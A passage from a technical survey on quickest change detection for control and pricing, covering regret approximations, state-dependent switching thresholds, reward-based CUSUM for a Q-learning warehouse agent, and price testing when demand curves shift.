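A controller that switches at time $\tau$ can earn less than the oracle in two ways. If it switches early, it uses $\pi_1$ under the old model for $\Gamma-\tau$ steps. If it switches late, it uses $\pi_0$ under the new model for $\tau-\Gamma$ steps. Once the model has changed and the controller has switched, both follow $\pi_1$, but possibly from different states, such as different stock levels.

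The exact regret is hard to work with because its last difference depends on the state at the change point. The controller cannot identify that point, so it would have to remember its whole history. Two approximations avoid this problem.

The first is fast mixing. Under a fixed policy $\pi$ and model $M$, the process gradually forgets where it started. If it forgets quickly, the expected discounted cost of $k$ steps is nearly the same from every starting state:

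$$J_k\approx\frac{1-\beta^k}{1-\beta}\,\bar c(\pi,M),$$

where $\bar c(\pi,M)$ is the long-run average cost per step. Suppose that after $t$ steps the distribution of states is within $Bb^t$ of its long-run form, with $b<1$. The error is then at most $2c_{\max}B\,(1-(\beta b)^k)/(1-\beta b)$, where $c_{\max}$ is the largest cost of a single step. Once both controllers follow $\pi_1$ under the new model, the approximation gives them equal costs, so their different states drop out.

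The second approximation is a discount factor near 1, for which $(1-\beta^k)/(1-\beta)$ is close to $k$. Regret then takes its two-term form, in which each loss per step is a difference in average cost:

$$\text{Reg}\approx\underbrace{\big[\bar c(\pi_1,M_0)-\bar c(\pi_0,M_0)\big]}_{\ell_F}\,E[(\Gamma-\tau)^+]+\underbrace{\big[\bar c(\pi_0,M_1)-\bar c(\pi_1,M_1)\big]}_{\ell_D}\,E[(\tau-\Gamma)^+].$$

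Take the warehouse of Banerjee and colleagues with room for 10 units and a penalty of 100 per lost sale, and suppose that the new demand is uniform from 0 to 10. The average daily costs are:

| Policy | Old demand | New demand |
|---|---|---|
| Earning policy (restock to 5) | 19.3 | 146.8 |
| New policy (restock to 10) | 42.0 | 30.0 |

Switching a day too early therefore costs 22.7, and a day too late costs 116.8. Fast mixing holds almost perfectly here because orders arrive immediately, so the controller starts each day with the same stock whatever it had left the night before.

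The second approximation needs more care. With $\rho=0.01$, a premature switch comes 100 days early on average. Discounting reduces those 100 days of losses to the equivalent of 91 days when $\beta=0.999$ and 50 days when $\beta=0.99$.

### Why a false alarm weighs so much

Under a geometric prior, the expected wait for the change is always $1/\rho$ steps, however long the controller has already waited. Hence $E[(\Gamma-\tau)^+]=P(\tau<\Gamma)/\rho$. Dividing the regret by $\ell_D$ then gives the criterion that Shiryaev's rule minimises for independent data:

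$$E[(\tau-\Gamma)^+]+\lambda\,P(\tau<\Gamma),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ell_F}{\rho\,\ell_D}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is the number of days of delay that count as much as one false alarm. It is 19.4 in the warehouse and 200 in the pastry shop. It is larger when changes are rarer, because the controller then uses the wrong policy for longer after a mistaken switch.

Much of this weight comes from the rule that the controller cannot switch back. A false alarm in the warehouse costs about 2,270, which is 100 days at 22.7. A controller that returned to the earning policy after three days would lose roughly 70, plus the cost of selling off the surplus. A policy that can reverse its switches can therefore act on much weaker evidence.

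### A threshold for every state

Dahlin and colleagues prove that the best single switch comes at

$$\tau^\star=\min\{t:\;p_t\ge p^\circ(s_t)\},$$

where $p_t$ is the belief that the change has happened and $p^\circ(s)$ is a threshold that depends on the current state. The proof first imposes an artificial deadline, at which the controller must switch if it has not done so already. Let $V_n(p,s)$ be the lowest expected cost with $n$ steps left. Then $V_0(p,s)=\lambda(1-p)$ and

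$$V_{n+1}(p,s)=\min\big\{\lambda(1-p),\;p+E[V_n(p',s')\mid p,s]\big\}.$$

The first option is to switch now and the second is to wait. The argument has three steps.

1. The expected later cost is concave in $p$. If $V_n$ is a minimum of straight lines in $p'$, then multiplying any of those lines by the probability of the next state gives a straight line in $p$, because the denominator in Bayes' rule cancels. A minimum of straight lines is concave, and so is a sum of such minima over the possible next states.
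2. As in Shiryaev's problem, the cost of waiting minus the cost of switching is therefore concave and crosses zero exactly once. The crossing point can differ between states because the later cost does.
3. Moving the deadline further away can only lower the cost, so the costs converge. The problem has no discounting, which rules out the usual proof that such a recursion has a unique solution. Dahlin and colleagues instead show directly that the limit is the lowest cost without a deadline.

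(For the first step, their written proof exchanges an average with a minimum, which would make every observation worthless. The argument above reaches the same conclusion without the exchange.)

The recursion can also be used to compute the thresholds on a grid of beliefs. No threshold exceeds odds of $\lambda$, because above those odds switching costs less than a single further step of waiting. No threshold is below odds of $\ell_F/\ell_D$, because below those odds switching one step later would be cheaper than switching now. In the warehouse, every threshold therefore lies between beliefs of 16% and 95%.

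Yakir had already proved the detection half of the theorem for processes with finitely many states in *Optimal detection of a change in distribution* (1994), as *Asymptotic Bayesian Theory of Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (2016) recounts. But Ford, Kennedy and colleagues claim a stronger result in *Exactly Optimal Quickest Change Detection of Markov Chains* (2023), that one constant threshold is exactly optimal in every state. They derive it from a similar claim in *Exactly Optimal Bayesian Quickest Change Detection for Hidden Markov Models* (2020).

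A small example contradicts the stronger claim. Suppose a process has a busy and a quiet state, with $\rho=0.01$ and $\lambda=20$. From the busy state, it stays busy with probability 99.9% before the change and turns quiet with probability 99.9% after it. From the quiet state, it turns busy with probability 10% under both models. When the controller is 90% sure that the change has happened, switching costs $20\times0.1=2$. In the busy state, the controller should wait, because one more observation will almost settle whether the change has happened and waiting for it costs about 1.1 in total. In the quiet state, it should switch immediately, because it would learn nothing for ten days on average, at a cost of about 0.9 a day, so no constant threshold gives the right decision in both states.

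The theorem compares only policies that switch once from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_1$. In the pastry shop, the best single switch comes on day 110 and earns about 215, compared with 253.4 for the two-threshold policy. A controller outside this class could also choose an order size between those of the two policies. The theorem therefore establishes optimality only within the class, and for an approximate regret, although the approximation is good when mixing is fast and $\beta$ is close to 1.

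### Penalising how early an alarm comes

The weight $\lambda$ treats all false alarms alike, which loses nothing under a geometric prior. Cooper and Meyn (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection Using Mismatched CUSUM*, keep the earliness itself in the criterion:

$$E\big[(\tau-\Gamma)^++\kappa\,(\Gamma-\tau)^+\big].$$

With $\kappa=\ell_F/\ell_D$, this is the approximate regret of Dahlin and colleagues divided by $\ell_D$. The two criteria differ when the process gives warning before it changes. In Cooper and Meyn's example, a driver hears a noise, then notices a loss of power, and an hour later the engine seizes. An alarm shortly before the failure is useful, but it counts as a complete error in the probability of a false alarm. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs* uses the same criterion to learn from data when to raise an alarm. In some of its tests, a rule that combined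 several CUSUM statistics did better than any threshold on a single one.

For Markov data, Cooper and Meyn show that the best CUSUM for this criterion adds a constant to the log-likelihood ratio at every step:

$$W_{n+1}=\max\{0,\;W_n+\log L+|\log(1-\rho)|\}.$$

This holds asymptotically, as $\kappa$ grows, for a geometric prior. With $\rho=0.01$ the constant is 0.01 nats. It resembles the constants that let a detector recover while it collects no evidence, but it comes from the prior rather than trial and error. The result requires the statistic to have no upward drift before the change, so it does not cover an earning policy that provides no information.

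Cooper and Meyn also approximate the lowest cost by

$$\frac{\log\kappa+\tfrac12\log\log\kappa+\alpha}{I+|\log(1-\rho)|},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that depends on the problem. In one of their simulations the approximation was close for $\kappa$ of 25 or more. Control problems can be far from that range. In the pastry shop $\kappa$ is 2, and in the warehouse it is 0.19, so $\log\kappa$ is negative and the formula has no meaning. Delay there costs about five times as much per day as earliness, whereas asymptotic detection theory assumes that earliness is by far the more expensive mistake.

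### Random problems with plenty of evidence

Dahlin and colleagues first tested their rule on a randomly generated problem with five states and three actions. The change reassigned the transition probabilities among the actions, so that one action began to behave as another had. They used $\beta=0.999$ and six values of $\rho$ from 0.0028 to 0.01, and averaged 6,000 runs for each. The single-switch rule's cost was 0.3% to 0.6% higher than that of a controller that observes the change, for example 68.04 against 67.68 at $\rho=0.01$. As $\rho$ rose, $\lambda$ fell, so the thresholds fell and false alarms became more frequent.

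If the controller that sees the change is close to the best possible, these results imply that probing, or any other improvement to the policy, could save only about half a percent. But evidence of a change accumulates quickly in this problem. Two sets of transition probabilities drawn in this way differ by roughly half a nat per step on average, more than twice the information rate in the shop where the share of buyers rises from 20% to 50%. The theory of Banerjee and colleagues therefore also predicts little benefit from a second threshold here. Dahlin and colleagues did not test a two-threshold policy or a constant threshold for comparison.

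### Two inventory studies that seem to disagree

Their second test uses the warehouse problem again, with room for 10 or 15 units and $\rho=0.01$. Averaged over 4,000 runs, the single switch cost 0.4% to 3.4% more than an oracle that sees the change, compared with 12% to 38% more for the single switch in the 2017 experiment by Banerjee and colleagues. At first sight, the newer rule seems to have removed most of the loss that the second threshold was meant to reduce.

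Several differences affect the comparison, including warehouse size. The largest percentages in 2017 came from a warehouse with room for 20 units, a size that Dahlin and colleagues did not test. With room for 10, which both studies tested, the 2017 percentages ranged from 12% to 19%.

Discounting explains much of the rest. Dahlin and colleagues used $\beta=0.999$, where the earlier study used 0.99. The higher value gives a loss at the change point about 1.8 times as much weight on average, but it raises the oracle's total cost more than sevenfold, because that total includes the ordinary cost of running the warehouse for hundreds of days after the change. The same delay is therefore about four times smaller as a percentage of the oracle's cost, which would make the 2017 single switch only about 3% to 5% worse than the oracle.

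The next table gives the absolute gaps, which avoid the problem of the denominator, for a warehouse with room for 10. The figures in brackets are the same gaps corrected for discounting and converted to the equivalent number of days of late detection, assuming that the new demand in both studies runs from 0 to 10.

| Penalty per lost sale | Single switch, 2017 | Two thresholds, 2017 | Single switch, 2022 |
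|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 283 (4.9) | 179 (3.1) | 73 (0.7) |
| 200 | 457 (3.6) | 283 (2.2) | 470 (2.0) |
| 300 | 370 (2.9) | 263 (2.1) | 154 (0.7) |

At face value, the 2022 single switch did better than both earlier policies in every row after accounting for discounting. The type of threshold cannot explain this, because the earning policy restocks to the same level every morning, which makes the next day's sales equally informative whatever stock was left over. The optimal threshold is therefore the same in every state the controller normally visits, and the rule of Dahlin and colleagues reduces to a constant threshold like the one Banerjee and colleagues tuned.

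The cost formula is not the explanation either. The formula Dahlin and colleagues printed applies the purchase price to the stock in hand instead of the order, which looks like a misprint. Charging for orders, as in the 2017 paper, reproduces all six of their published values of $\lambda$ almost exactly, including 19.39 for the first row, where the printed formula would give about 17.

The 2022 gaps are suspiciously small. A controller that detects the change from sales must go through at least one day of new demand with the old stock level, unless it has already switched by mistake, which costs more. Its regret should therefore be at least about the cost of one day's delay, but four of the six gaps are smaller than that. For example, with room for 15 units and a penalty of 300, one day's delay costs about 810, or 740 after discounting, while the reported gap is 222.

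One possible reason, suggested by the costs of the controller that sees the change, is that the published figures leave out the penalties for lost sales. Raising the penalty from 100 to 200 does not alter this controller's policy, but the controller still loses a few sales before the change, so its total cost should rise by about 205. The published cost rises by 41 in the smaller warehouse and 3 in the larger one. A calculation without the penalties matches all six of this controller's published costs to within 0.2%, while one that includes them gives costs 0.5% to 2% higher than published.

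The most likely explanation is that the simulated totals omit the penalties, although the controller accounted for them when choosing its policies and thresholds. Late detection would then have saved money in the simulation, because a nearly empty warehouse has low holding costs, and the reported gaps would reflect only false alarms. The 3.4% figure is therefore poor evidence that a single switch is nearly as good as observing the change directly.

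The best single switch for this warehouse uses a constant threshold, so the 2017 comparison by Banerjee and colleagues had already tested two thresholds against roughly the best rule that switches once, and two thresholds cost less. Faster evidence probably explains only part of that saving, so the result may not carry over to problems where probing itself only adds cost. Neither study tested a problem in which state-dependent thresholds matter and the earning policy gives little evidence of a change. A decisive experiment would run both policies on such a problem, with the same change dates and discount factor.

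## A warehouse that learns its ordering policy: two thresholds without a known model

Almost every switching rule so far has needed the demand distribution before the change, and usually the one after it as well. Chen, Banerjee and colleagues describe an agent that needs neither. It runs a warehouse without a model of demand, learns what to order from its daily profit, and has to detect when what it has learned no longer applies.

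The warehouse has room for 5 or 7 units. Orders arrive immediately, unsold units carry over to the next day, and daily demand is Poisson. A unit costs 3 to buy, sells for 8 and costs 2 for every night it stays unsold. Each order adds a fixed cost of 0.5, and the rent is 4.8 a day.

### Learning from profit alone

The agent uses Q-learning. It keeps a table with an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every stock level $s$ and order $a$, which estimates the total discounted reward from placing that order and acting optimally afterwards. After a day with profit $R$ that ends with stock $s'$, the agent corrects one entry:

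$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\Big[R+\beta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big].$$

The bracket is the amount by which the day turned out better than the table predicted. The update adds a fraction of this amount, set by the learning rate $\alpha$, to the table entry, and it doesn't use demand probabilities. If a day turns out 10 better than predicted and $\alpha=0.05$, the entry rises by 0.5.

The agent has to keep trying every order at every stock level, so it orders at random with a small probability and otherwise picks the order with the highest entry in its table. The learning rate and the probability of a random order both start at 0.2, fall to 0.05 over the first 150 days, and stay there, so the agent never stops experimenting or revising its table. It would eventually adapt to new demand even if it didn't detect the change, but it would start from outdated estimates and learn slowly.

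### A CUSUM on rewards

Without $T_0$ and $T_1$ the agent cannot compute a likelihood ratio. Chen and colleagues use a nonparametric CUSUM instead, which tracks the reward. The agent measures the mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ of its daily reward over a period when learning has settled, days 500 to 600 in the simulations. To watch for a fall in reward, it then computes

$$W_{n+1}=\max\{0,\;W_n+\mu_0-R_{n+1}-\eta\sigma_0\}.$$

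The tolerance $\eta$ is the number of standard deviations by which the average reward must fall before $W$ tends to rise. To watch for a rise in reward, the agent swaps $\mu_0$ and $R_{n+1}$.

Suppose the agent restocks to 4 units every morning and demand averages 4 a day. Then $\mu_0$ is about 9.2 and $\sigma_0$ about 11.1. With $\eta=0.92$, the statistic rises on any day that earns less than about $-0.9$. If the agent buys 3 units and sells none, it earns $-22.3$ that day, which adds 21.4 to the statistic, about a third of an alarm threshold of $6\sigma_0$.

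Rewards provide little evidence of a change. Banerjee and colleagues consider states and actions more informative, and would use rewards for detection only when the change does not affect the transition probabilities. Chen and colleagues use rewards because tracking a model with many states soon becomes intractable. That is a good reason in a large problem, but in a warehouse with six stock levels the agent could easily monitor its sales instead.

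Rewards on successive days also depend on each other, whereas standard sequential tests assume independence. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, found correlations that lasted hundreds of steps in a simulated running robot. In the warehouse, one day's profit has a correlation of about $-0.28$ with the next day's, because the agent pays today to replace what it sold yesterday. Good and bad days partly cancel, so a tolerance based on the daily spread overstates the noise in a long run of days. Greenberg and Mannor's test weights rewards by the inverse of their covariance matrix and sets its threshold by resampling recorded episodes. It requires a fixed policy, so it would suit a probing agent better than one that is still learning.

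### Probing without learning

The single-switch agent goes on learning while it watches $W$. When $W$ exceeds a threshold, it resets its table and both rates and starts to learn the new policy. The two-threshold agent behaves differently once it becomes suspicious:

1. While $W\le B$, it follows the learned policy and keeps updating its table.
2. While $B<W\le A$, it fills the warehouse every morning and leaves the table unchanged.
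3. When $W>A$, it resets the table and the rates, as the single-switch agent does.

Pausing matters because learning can hide a fall in demand. An agent that keeps learning gradually orders less, so its profit recovers and the change becomes harder to detect. If demand falls from 4 to 1.8, an agent that restocked to 4 and then adapted fully would earn about 0.4 a day, only 0.8 standard deviations below its old average. That is within the tolerance of 0.92, so the statistic would tend to fall back towards zero.

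### Why the probe is a full warehouse

When the warehouse is full, sales follow demand closely, whether demand rises or falls. When demand rises from 2 to 4, average sales go from 1.8 to 2.7 if the agent restocks to 3, but from 2.0 to 3.6 if it restocks to 5. When demand falls from 4 to 1.8, sales drop by half a unit with a stock of 2 and by 1.8 units with a stock of 5, and the leftover goods add holding costs.

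For a room of 5 units, the next table shows average delays in steps and, in brackets, the share of runs that gave a false alarm.

| Average demand | Tolerance $\eta$ | Full warehouse | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 1.8 | 0.92 | 96 (0.9%) | 228 (0.9%) |
| 4 → 1.8 | 0.7 | 26 (0.8%) | 53 (0.8%) |
| 3 → 1 | 0.9 | 48.9 (0.91%) | 165 (0.96%) |
| 3 → 1 | 0.7 | 17.5 (0.89%) | 22 (0.94%) |
| 3.5 → 2.5 | 0.2 | 89 (0.69%) | 170 (0.73%) |
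| 3.5 → 2.5 | 0.1 | 109 (0.84%) | 160 (1.01%) |
| 2 → 4 | 0.3 | 19 (0.66%) | 175 (1.01%) |
| 2 → 4 | 0.1 | 20 (0.88%) | 100 (0.92%) |
| 1.5 → 3.5 | 0.4 | 13 (0.74%) | 95 (0.83%) |
| 1.5 → 3.5 | 0.3 | 12 (0.84%) | 35 (0.96%) |
| 2 → 3 | 0.2 | 63 (0.72%) | 344 (0.92%) |
| 2 → 3 | 0.05 | 50 (1.0%) | 225 (1.0%) |

The full warehouse was faster in all twelve settings, without more false alarms. It helped most when demand rose, as one would expect.

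The tolerance affects the delay about as much as the policy does. For the fall from 4 to 1.8, lowering $\eta$ from 0.92 to 0.7 cuts the learned policy's delay from 228 steps to 53, a larger reduction than filling the warehouse gives at the higher tolerance. If each policy uses the better of its two tolerances, detection with a full warehouse is between 1.3 and 5 times as fast as with the learned policy. At the tolerances in the table's first and seventh rows, it is 2.4 and 9 times as fast.

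Chen and colleagues claim that this probe is universal. They support the claim with simulations but do not prove it. The proof for known models covers tests that use the whole sales record, and it does not extend to a CUSUM on rewards.

Suppose demand is 1 or 3 with equal probability, then becomes 0 or 4 with equal probability. If the agent restocks to 3, the best level before the change, its average profit falls by 3.25 a day. If it restocks to 5, average sales stay at 2 and average profit rises by 0.25 a day because the agent places fewer orders. The change is then hard to detect from average profit, although the first day's sales would be enough to detect it.

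The agent measures $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ under the learned policy but compares them with profits under the probe, and filling the warehouse can lower profit by itself. With demand of 1.5, the best stock is 2, and moving to 5 reduces the average profit by about half a standard deviation even though demand is unchanged. That exceeds the tolerance of 0.4 in the table for this demand. Chen and colleagues suggest running the statistics for a rise and for a fall in parallel when the direction is unknown. An agent that did so here would tend to confirm any false suspicion of a fall, because its own probes would lower profit. Measuring a separate baseline for the probing policy beforehand would avoid this.

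### Shorter delays and higher rewards

Chen and colleagues also compared rewards over 10,000 runs, each lasting 5,000 days with a change on day 1,000. Demand fell from 4 to 1.8 in the warehouse with room for 5, and from 6 to 2.5 in the one with room for 7. The discount factor was 0.9999, and discounting restarted at the change. The oracle was given the change point but had to learn both policies.

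| Room | Agent | Average delay | Missed changes | False alarms | Reward after the change | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Two thresholds | 145 | 1.16% | 1.06% | 264 | 8,376 |
| 5 | Single switch | 227 | 2.09% | 1.13% | 185 | 8,310 |
| 5 | Oracle | 0 | 0% | 0% | 424 | 8,601 |
| 5 | Ignores the change | – | 100% | – | −3,210 | 4,928 |
| 7 | Two thresholds | 63 | 0.41% | 0.82% | 603 | 10,645 |
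| 7 | Single switch | 139 | 1.26% | 0.96% | 521 | 10,552 |
| 7 | Oracle | 0 | 0% | 0% | 718 | 10,812 |
| 7 | Ignores the change | – | 100% | – | −3,838 | 6,251 |

The second threshold cut the average delay by 36% in the smaller warehouse and 55% in the larger one, but raised total reward by less than 1% in both. In reward earned after the change, the two-threshold agent recovered 33% of the gap between the single switch and the oracle in the smaller warehouse, and 42% in the larger one.

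The few missed changes have a large effect on the average delays, because each miss counts as a detection on the last day, 4,000 steps late. Without the misses, the average delays were about 99 steps against 145 in the smaller warehouse and 47 against 89 in the larger. About 1% of the runs therefore account for nearly half of the difference in average delay.

Both averages leave out the runs with a false alarm. This hardly affects the comparison between the two agents, whose false-alarm rates are nearly equal, but it makes both look better than they should relative to the oracle.

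A more serious problem is that neither comparison tests the trade-off between earning and checking. In the long run, raising the restocking level to $y$ changes the average daily profit by $7\,P(\text{demand}\ge y)-2$, before the small fixed cost of ordering. With demand of 4 and room for 5, the fifth unit is still worth stocking, and so is the seventh with demand of 6. The best policy before the change is therefore to fill the warehouse, which is what the probe does.

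The agents had probably not learned this. In the smaller warehouse, the agent that ignored the change lost 3,210 afterwards. Restocking to 4 every day would lose about 3,190, and restocking to 5 about 8,900, so the learned policy seems to have been one unit short on average. At that stock level, the fall in demand lowers the average reward by 0.92 standard deviations, which equals the tolerance in this comparison. The single-switch agent's statistic then does not tend to rise after the change, and it crosses its threshold only through a run of bad days. Filling the warehouse increases the drop to 1.08 standard deviations, so the statistic tends to rise.

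The gain therefore seems to come from correcting a learning error and from pausing both learning and random orders. A single-switch agent with $\eta=0.7$ would probably have beaten the two-threshold agent in the table, since it needed only 53 steps in the delay test. However, the two-threshold agent would also have gained from a lower tolerance. Chen and colleagues did not test an agent that pauses learning at $B$ but keeps to its learned policy. Such a test would show how much the full warehouse itself contributes.

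The rewards for the larger warehouse are also hard to reconcile with the printed parameters. Filling it every morning should earn about 17,800 before the change, but all the agents earned only about 10,000. Either they learned very badly or the experiment used a parameter that differs from the printed one.

### A cap on what a cleverer policy can gain

Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem, for an agent that knows both models. Let this agent follow $\pi_0$, detect the change at time $\tau$ with the best detection rule and then adopt $\pi_1$. If $M$ bounds the rewards, the agent's loss against the oracle is at most about

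$$M\,\mathbb{E}[(\tau-\Gamma)^+]+\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small allowance for the different states in which the two may find themselves at the switch. The reasoning is short. Both earn the same until the change, the agent can lose at most $M$ on each day of delay, and afterwards both follow $\pi_1$.

The theorem also limits how much a second threshold can help. When the oracle is close to the best possible policy, no policy can earn much more than the oracle, so the most any policy can gain over the single switch is about what the single switch loses to the oracle.

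The cap is numerically very loose. Daily profit in the smaller warehouse can range from $-30.3$ to 35.2, so $M$ should be 65.5 when negative rewards are allowed. Over a delay of 227 days, the cap allows a loss of nearly 15,000, while the single-switch agent lost 239 after the change. The average loss per day of late switching, about 1 here, gives a far more useful estimate than the largest possible daily loss.

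The proof is a sketch, and it leaves out false alarms. An agent can make its delay arbitrarily short by lowering its threshold, so a complete bound needs a term for switching too early, like the one in the regret formula of Dahlin and colleagues. The sketch also assumes an information rate high enough to make the delay short. If the earning policy yields no information about the change, a rule that waits for evidence has an infinite expected delay, and there is no cap. The theorem therefore limits the value of a second threshold where changes are easy to detect, but leaves open the cases for which Banerjee and colleagues designed theirs.

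It also does not cover agents that have to learn. In the smaller warehouse, an agent that knew the best policy for the new demand would earn about 1,350 after the change, whereas the oracle earned 424 because it had to learn that policy. This loss of about 930 is nearly four times what the single-switch agent lost by detecting the change late.

Better starting values for the new table could thus help more than faster detection. Chen and colleagues found that starting with a table that favours smaller orders at higher stock levels sped up learning when demand was high, while random starting values did best when demand was low. Their agents choose the new table according to the new demand, so they need some information about that demand when the alarm sounds.

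### Choosing thresholds and coping with further changes

The simulations contain one change, which comes after the agent has had 1,000 days to learn. Chen and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, aiming for a false-alarm rate of about 1%. In the smaller warehouse, the single-threshold agent switches at $6\sigma_0$, and the two-threshold agent uses $3.35\sigma_0$ and $6.67\sigma_0$. In the larger warehouse, the single threshold is $8\sigma_0$, and the two thresholds are $4\sigma_0$ and $6.9\sigma_0$. Chen and colleagues give no rule for finding such values without simulating the change.

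Thresholds that suit one problem can fail badly on another. Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, tested the model-based two-threshold policy on random decision problems, with thresholds $A=1{,}000$ and $B=500$. On problems with five states and actions, the policy found 80% of the changes to within 100 steps, and 71% of its alarms were correct. On problems with eight or twelve states and actions, both figures fell to zero. They averaged only 20 runs and did not retune the thresholds for the larger problems, so the result shows how poorly thresholds transfer but is weak evidence of how well the policy could do.

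Their own method, Context Q-learning, keeps a separate table for each model and reuses it when that model returns. In an environment that switched between two models three times, Context Q-learning earned 946 on average, against 867 for ordinary Q-learning. Chen and colleagues' agents would discard what they had learned at every alarm. But Context Q-learning must be given the order of the models in advance.

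An agent can also fill the warehouse on a random schedule instead of waiting until it suspects a change. Amiri and colleagues study this approach for an unknown number of changes, with immediate delivery. Their agent checks often for large changes, which a short block of days with a full warehouse reveals, and rarely for small ones, which need a long block. Over $T$ days with $S$ stable periods, its expected regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{ST}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that no method can improve on that rate. The adaptive agents with one or two thresholds have no comparable guarantee.

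For goods that last a single day, even scheduled probes may be unnecessary. In *Learning When to Restart*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) have the agent order the largest quantity its data have not ruled out, and restart when the distribution of sales shifts. They prove the same $\sqrt{ST}$ rate up to logarithmic factors. This works when demand varies continuously, because the best order then depends only on how often demand stays below it, which the agent can see from leftover goods. A change that affects only demand above the current order does not change the best order. This reasoning fails for the pastry shop because demand there is often exactly two, so a sellout could mean that two customers came or five.

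## Pricing when demand may shift: Bayesian and minimax answers

A seller who posts a price and sees only whether each customer buys learns only what share of customers would pay that price. A shift in demand can therefore be obvious at one price and invisible at another, and no single price is sure to reveal every shift. Inventory decisions differ in this respect, because a larger stock reveals everything about demand that a smaller one would.

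### Two demand curves that cross

Suppose a museum hires out an audio guide that costs nothing to lend, at a price $x$ between 3 and 7. The share of visitors who take it is

$$d_0(x)=1-0.1x\ \text{ before the change},\qquad d_1(x)=0.75-0.05x\ \text{ after it}.$$

Visitors now differ more in what they would pay. More of them than before would pay 7, and more would refuse to pay even 3, but half of all visitors would still pay 5.

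| Price | Share who buy, before | Share who buy, after | Revenue per visitor, before | Revenue per visitor, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 40% | 2.1 | 2.8 |

The best price is 5 before the change and 7 after it. At 5, the probability of a purchase is the same under both demand curves, so purchases and refusals both have a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot reveal the change. At 7, a purchase has a likelihood ratio of $0.4/0.3\approx1.33$ and a refusal has one of $0.6/0.7\approx0.86$. The information rate is therefore 0.023 nats per visitor, so the seller needs about 200 visitors at 7 to accumulate the 4.6 nats that correspond to odds of 100 to 1.

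Testing at 7 loses 0.4 in revenue per visitor before the change, and a test price closer to 5 would not make the evidence much cheaper. The old revenue curve peaks at 5, so a price of $5+z$ loses only $0.1z^2$ per visitor. But the gap between the two demand curves grows in proportion to $z$, and the evidence grows roughly with the square of that gap. A price of 5.20 therefore loses a hundredth as much per visitor as a price of 7 and yields about a hundredth as much evidence. At any test price, each nat of evidence costs between 17 and 21 in lost revenue.

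*Perishability of Data* (2017) uses this tradeoff between revenue and information to derive a lower bound on lost revenue. Customers' valuations of a product depend on $d$ features and drift over time. The valuations shift by a distance $\delta$ so small that no pricing policy can identify the change over $N$ sales without losing revenue of order $N\delta^2/d$. The seller must either accept that loss or keep charging outdated prices.

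### One change at an unknown time

Besbes and Zeevi study the case of a single change in *On the Minimax Complexity of Pricing in a Changing Environment* (2011). The seller knows the distributions of customers' willingness to pay before and after the change, but doesn't know when the change happens and has no prior for its date. They look for the policy that minimises the maximum regret against the oracle, with few restrictions on the distributions or the pattern of customer arrivals.

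The problem arises in practice in lending, where the interest rate is the price and the lender sees only whether an applicant accepts. Besbes and Zeevi split an online car lender's records into two six-month periods and found that applicants' estimated response to interest rates differed significantly between the two periods.

They derive lower bounds on the worst-case regret, give pricing strategies whose regret is of the same order, and examine when price experiments are necessary. How fast the regret must grow with the number of customers $N$ depends on whether the seller can detect the change while charging the old price.

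**The change is visible at the old price.** Suppose that after the change 60% of visitors would pay 5 and 50% would pay 7. Sales at 5 now give 0.020 nats of evidence per visitor, so the seller need not experiment. A CUSUM with its threshold at $\log N$ raises a false alarm at most about once in $N$ visitors, and the seller can reverse the mistake because sales at 7 are informative too. The delay is about $\log N/0.020$ visitors and the seller loses 0.5 on each, so regret grows with $\log N$.

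No policy can do better than that order. A seller who reacts to a change within $m$ visitors will also react to some misleading runs of $m$ visitors. The chance that a given run is misleading shrinks exponentially with $m$, but a season contains about $N/m$ runs. Unless $m$ grows with $\log N$, false reactions lose more revenue than the faster response saves.

**The change is invisible at the old price.** With the original curves, the seller can detect a change only by testing another price, and each test loses some revenue. Suppose the seller would test $n$ visitors on average in a season without a change. If the season is divided into $K$ equal periods, at least one contains no more than $n/K$ tests on average. When $K$ is a large enough multiple of $n$, these are too few to distinguish the curves, so a change at the start of that period would probably go unnoticed until its end, losing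 about $0.3N/K$. The loss from testing therefore grows in proportion to $n$, and the loss from late detection in proportion to $N/n$. The larger of the two is smallest when $n$ is of order $\sqrt N$, so regret of that order is unavoidable.

### How often to test

A rule with only a lower threshold $B$ achieves this order in the museum. The seller computes the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic $R$, charging 5 while $R\le B$ and 7 while $R>B$. Each visitor at 5 adds 1 to $R$. Each visitor at 7 changes $R$ to $1.33(1+R)$ after a purchase or $0.86(1+R)$ after a refusal. Because 7 is both the test price and the new price, the rule needs no upper threshold $A$, and the seller can return to 5 whenever refusals bring $R$ back to $B$ or below.

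Two rough calculations give the cost when $B$ is large:

1. Before the change, a test lowers $\log R$ by 0.0216 on average, and an ordinary visitor raises it by about $1/B$. For these to balance, the seller must test a share of about $46/B$ of all visitors. At 0.4 per test, this costs $18.5/B$ per visitor.
2. After the change, tests tend to raise $\log R$, but bad luck can still push it below $B$. These setbacks add up to about 1 on average before the statistic climbs away for good, and the seller needs $B$ ordinary visitors to make up for a setback of 1. So about $B$ more visitors see the old price, at a loss of 0.3 each.

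The worst-case regret over $N$ visitors is then about

$$\frac{18.5\,N}{B}+0.3\,B,$$

which is smallest at $B\approx7.9\sqrt N$, where it equals about $4.7\sqrt N$.

The seller therefore tests a smaller share of visitors when the horizon is longer. With 10,000 visitors, $B$ is about 785 and the seller tests 5.9% of them. With a million visitors, $B$ is about 7,850 and the share falls to 0.59%, though that is still ten times as many people. The share falls because reacting late to a change affects a smaller part of a long season, while the cost of testing at a constant rate keeps adding up. With fewer than about 250 visitors, testing under this rule would cost more than ignoring the change.

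| Seller | Worst-case regret, 10,000 visitors | Worst-case regret, 1,000,000 visitors |
|---|---|---|
| Never tests | 3,000 | 300,000 |
| Tests a random share of visitors | 1,400 | 17,100 |
| Tests while $R>B$ | 470 | 4,700 |
| Needs no tests (change visible at 5) | 230 | 340 |

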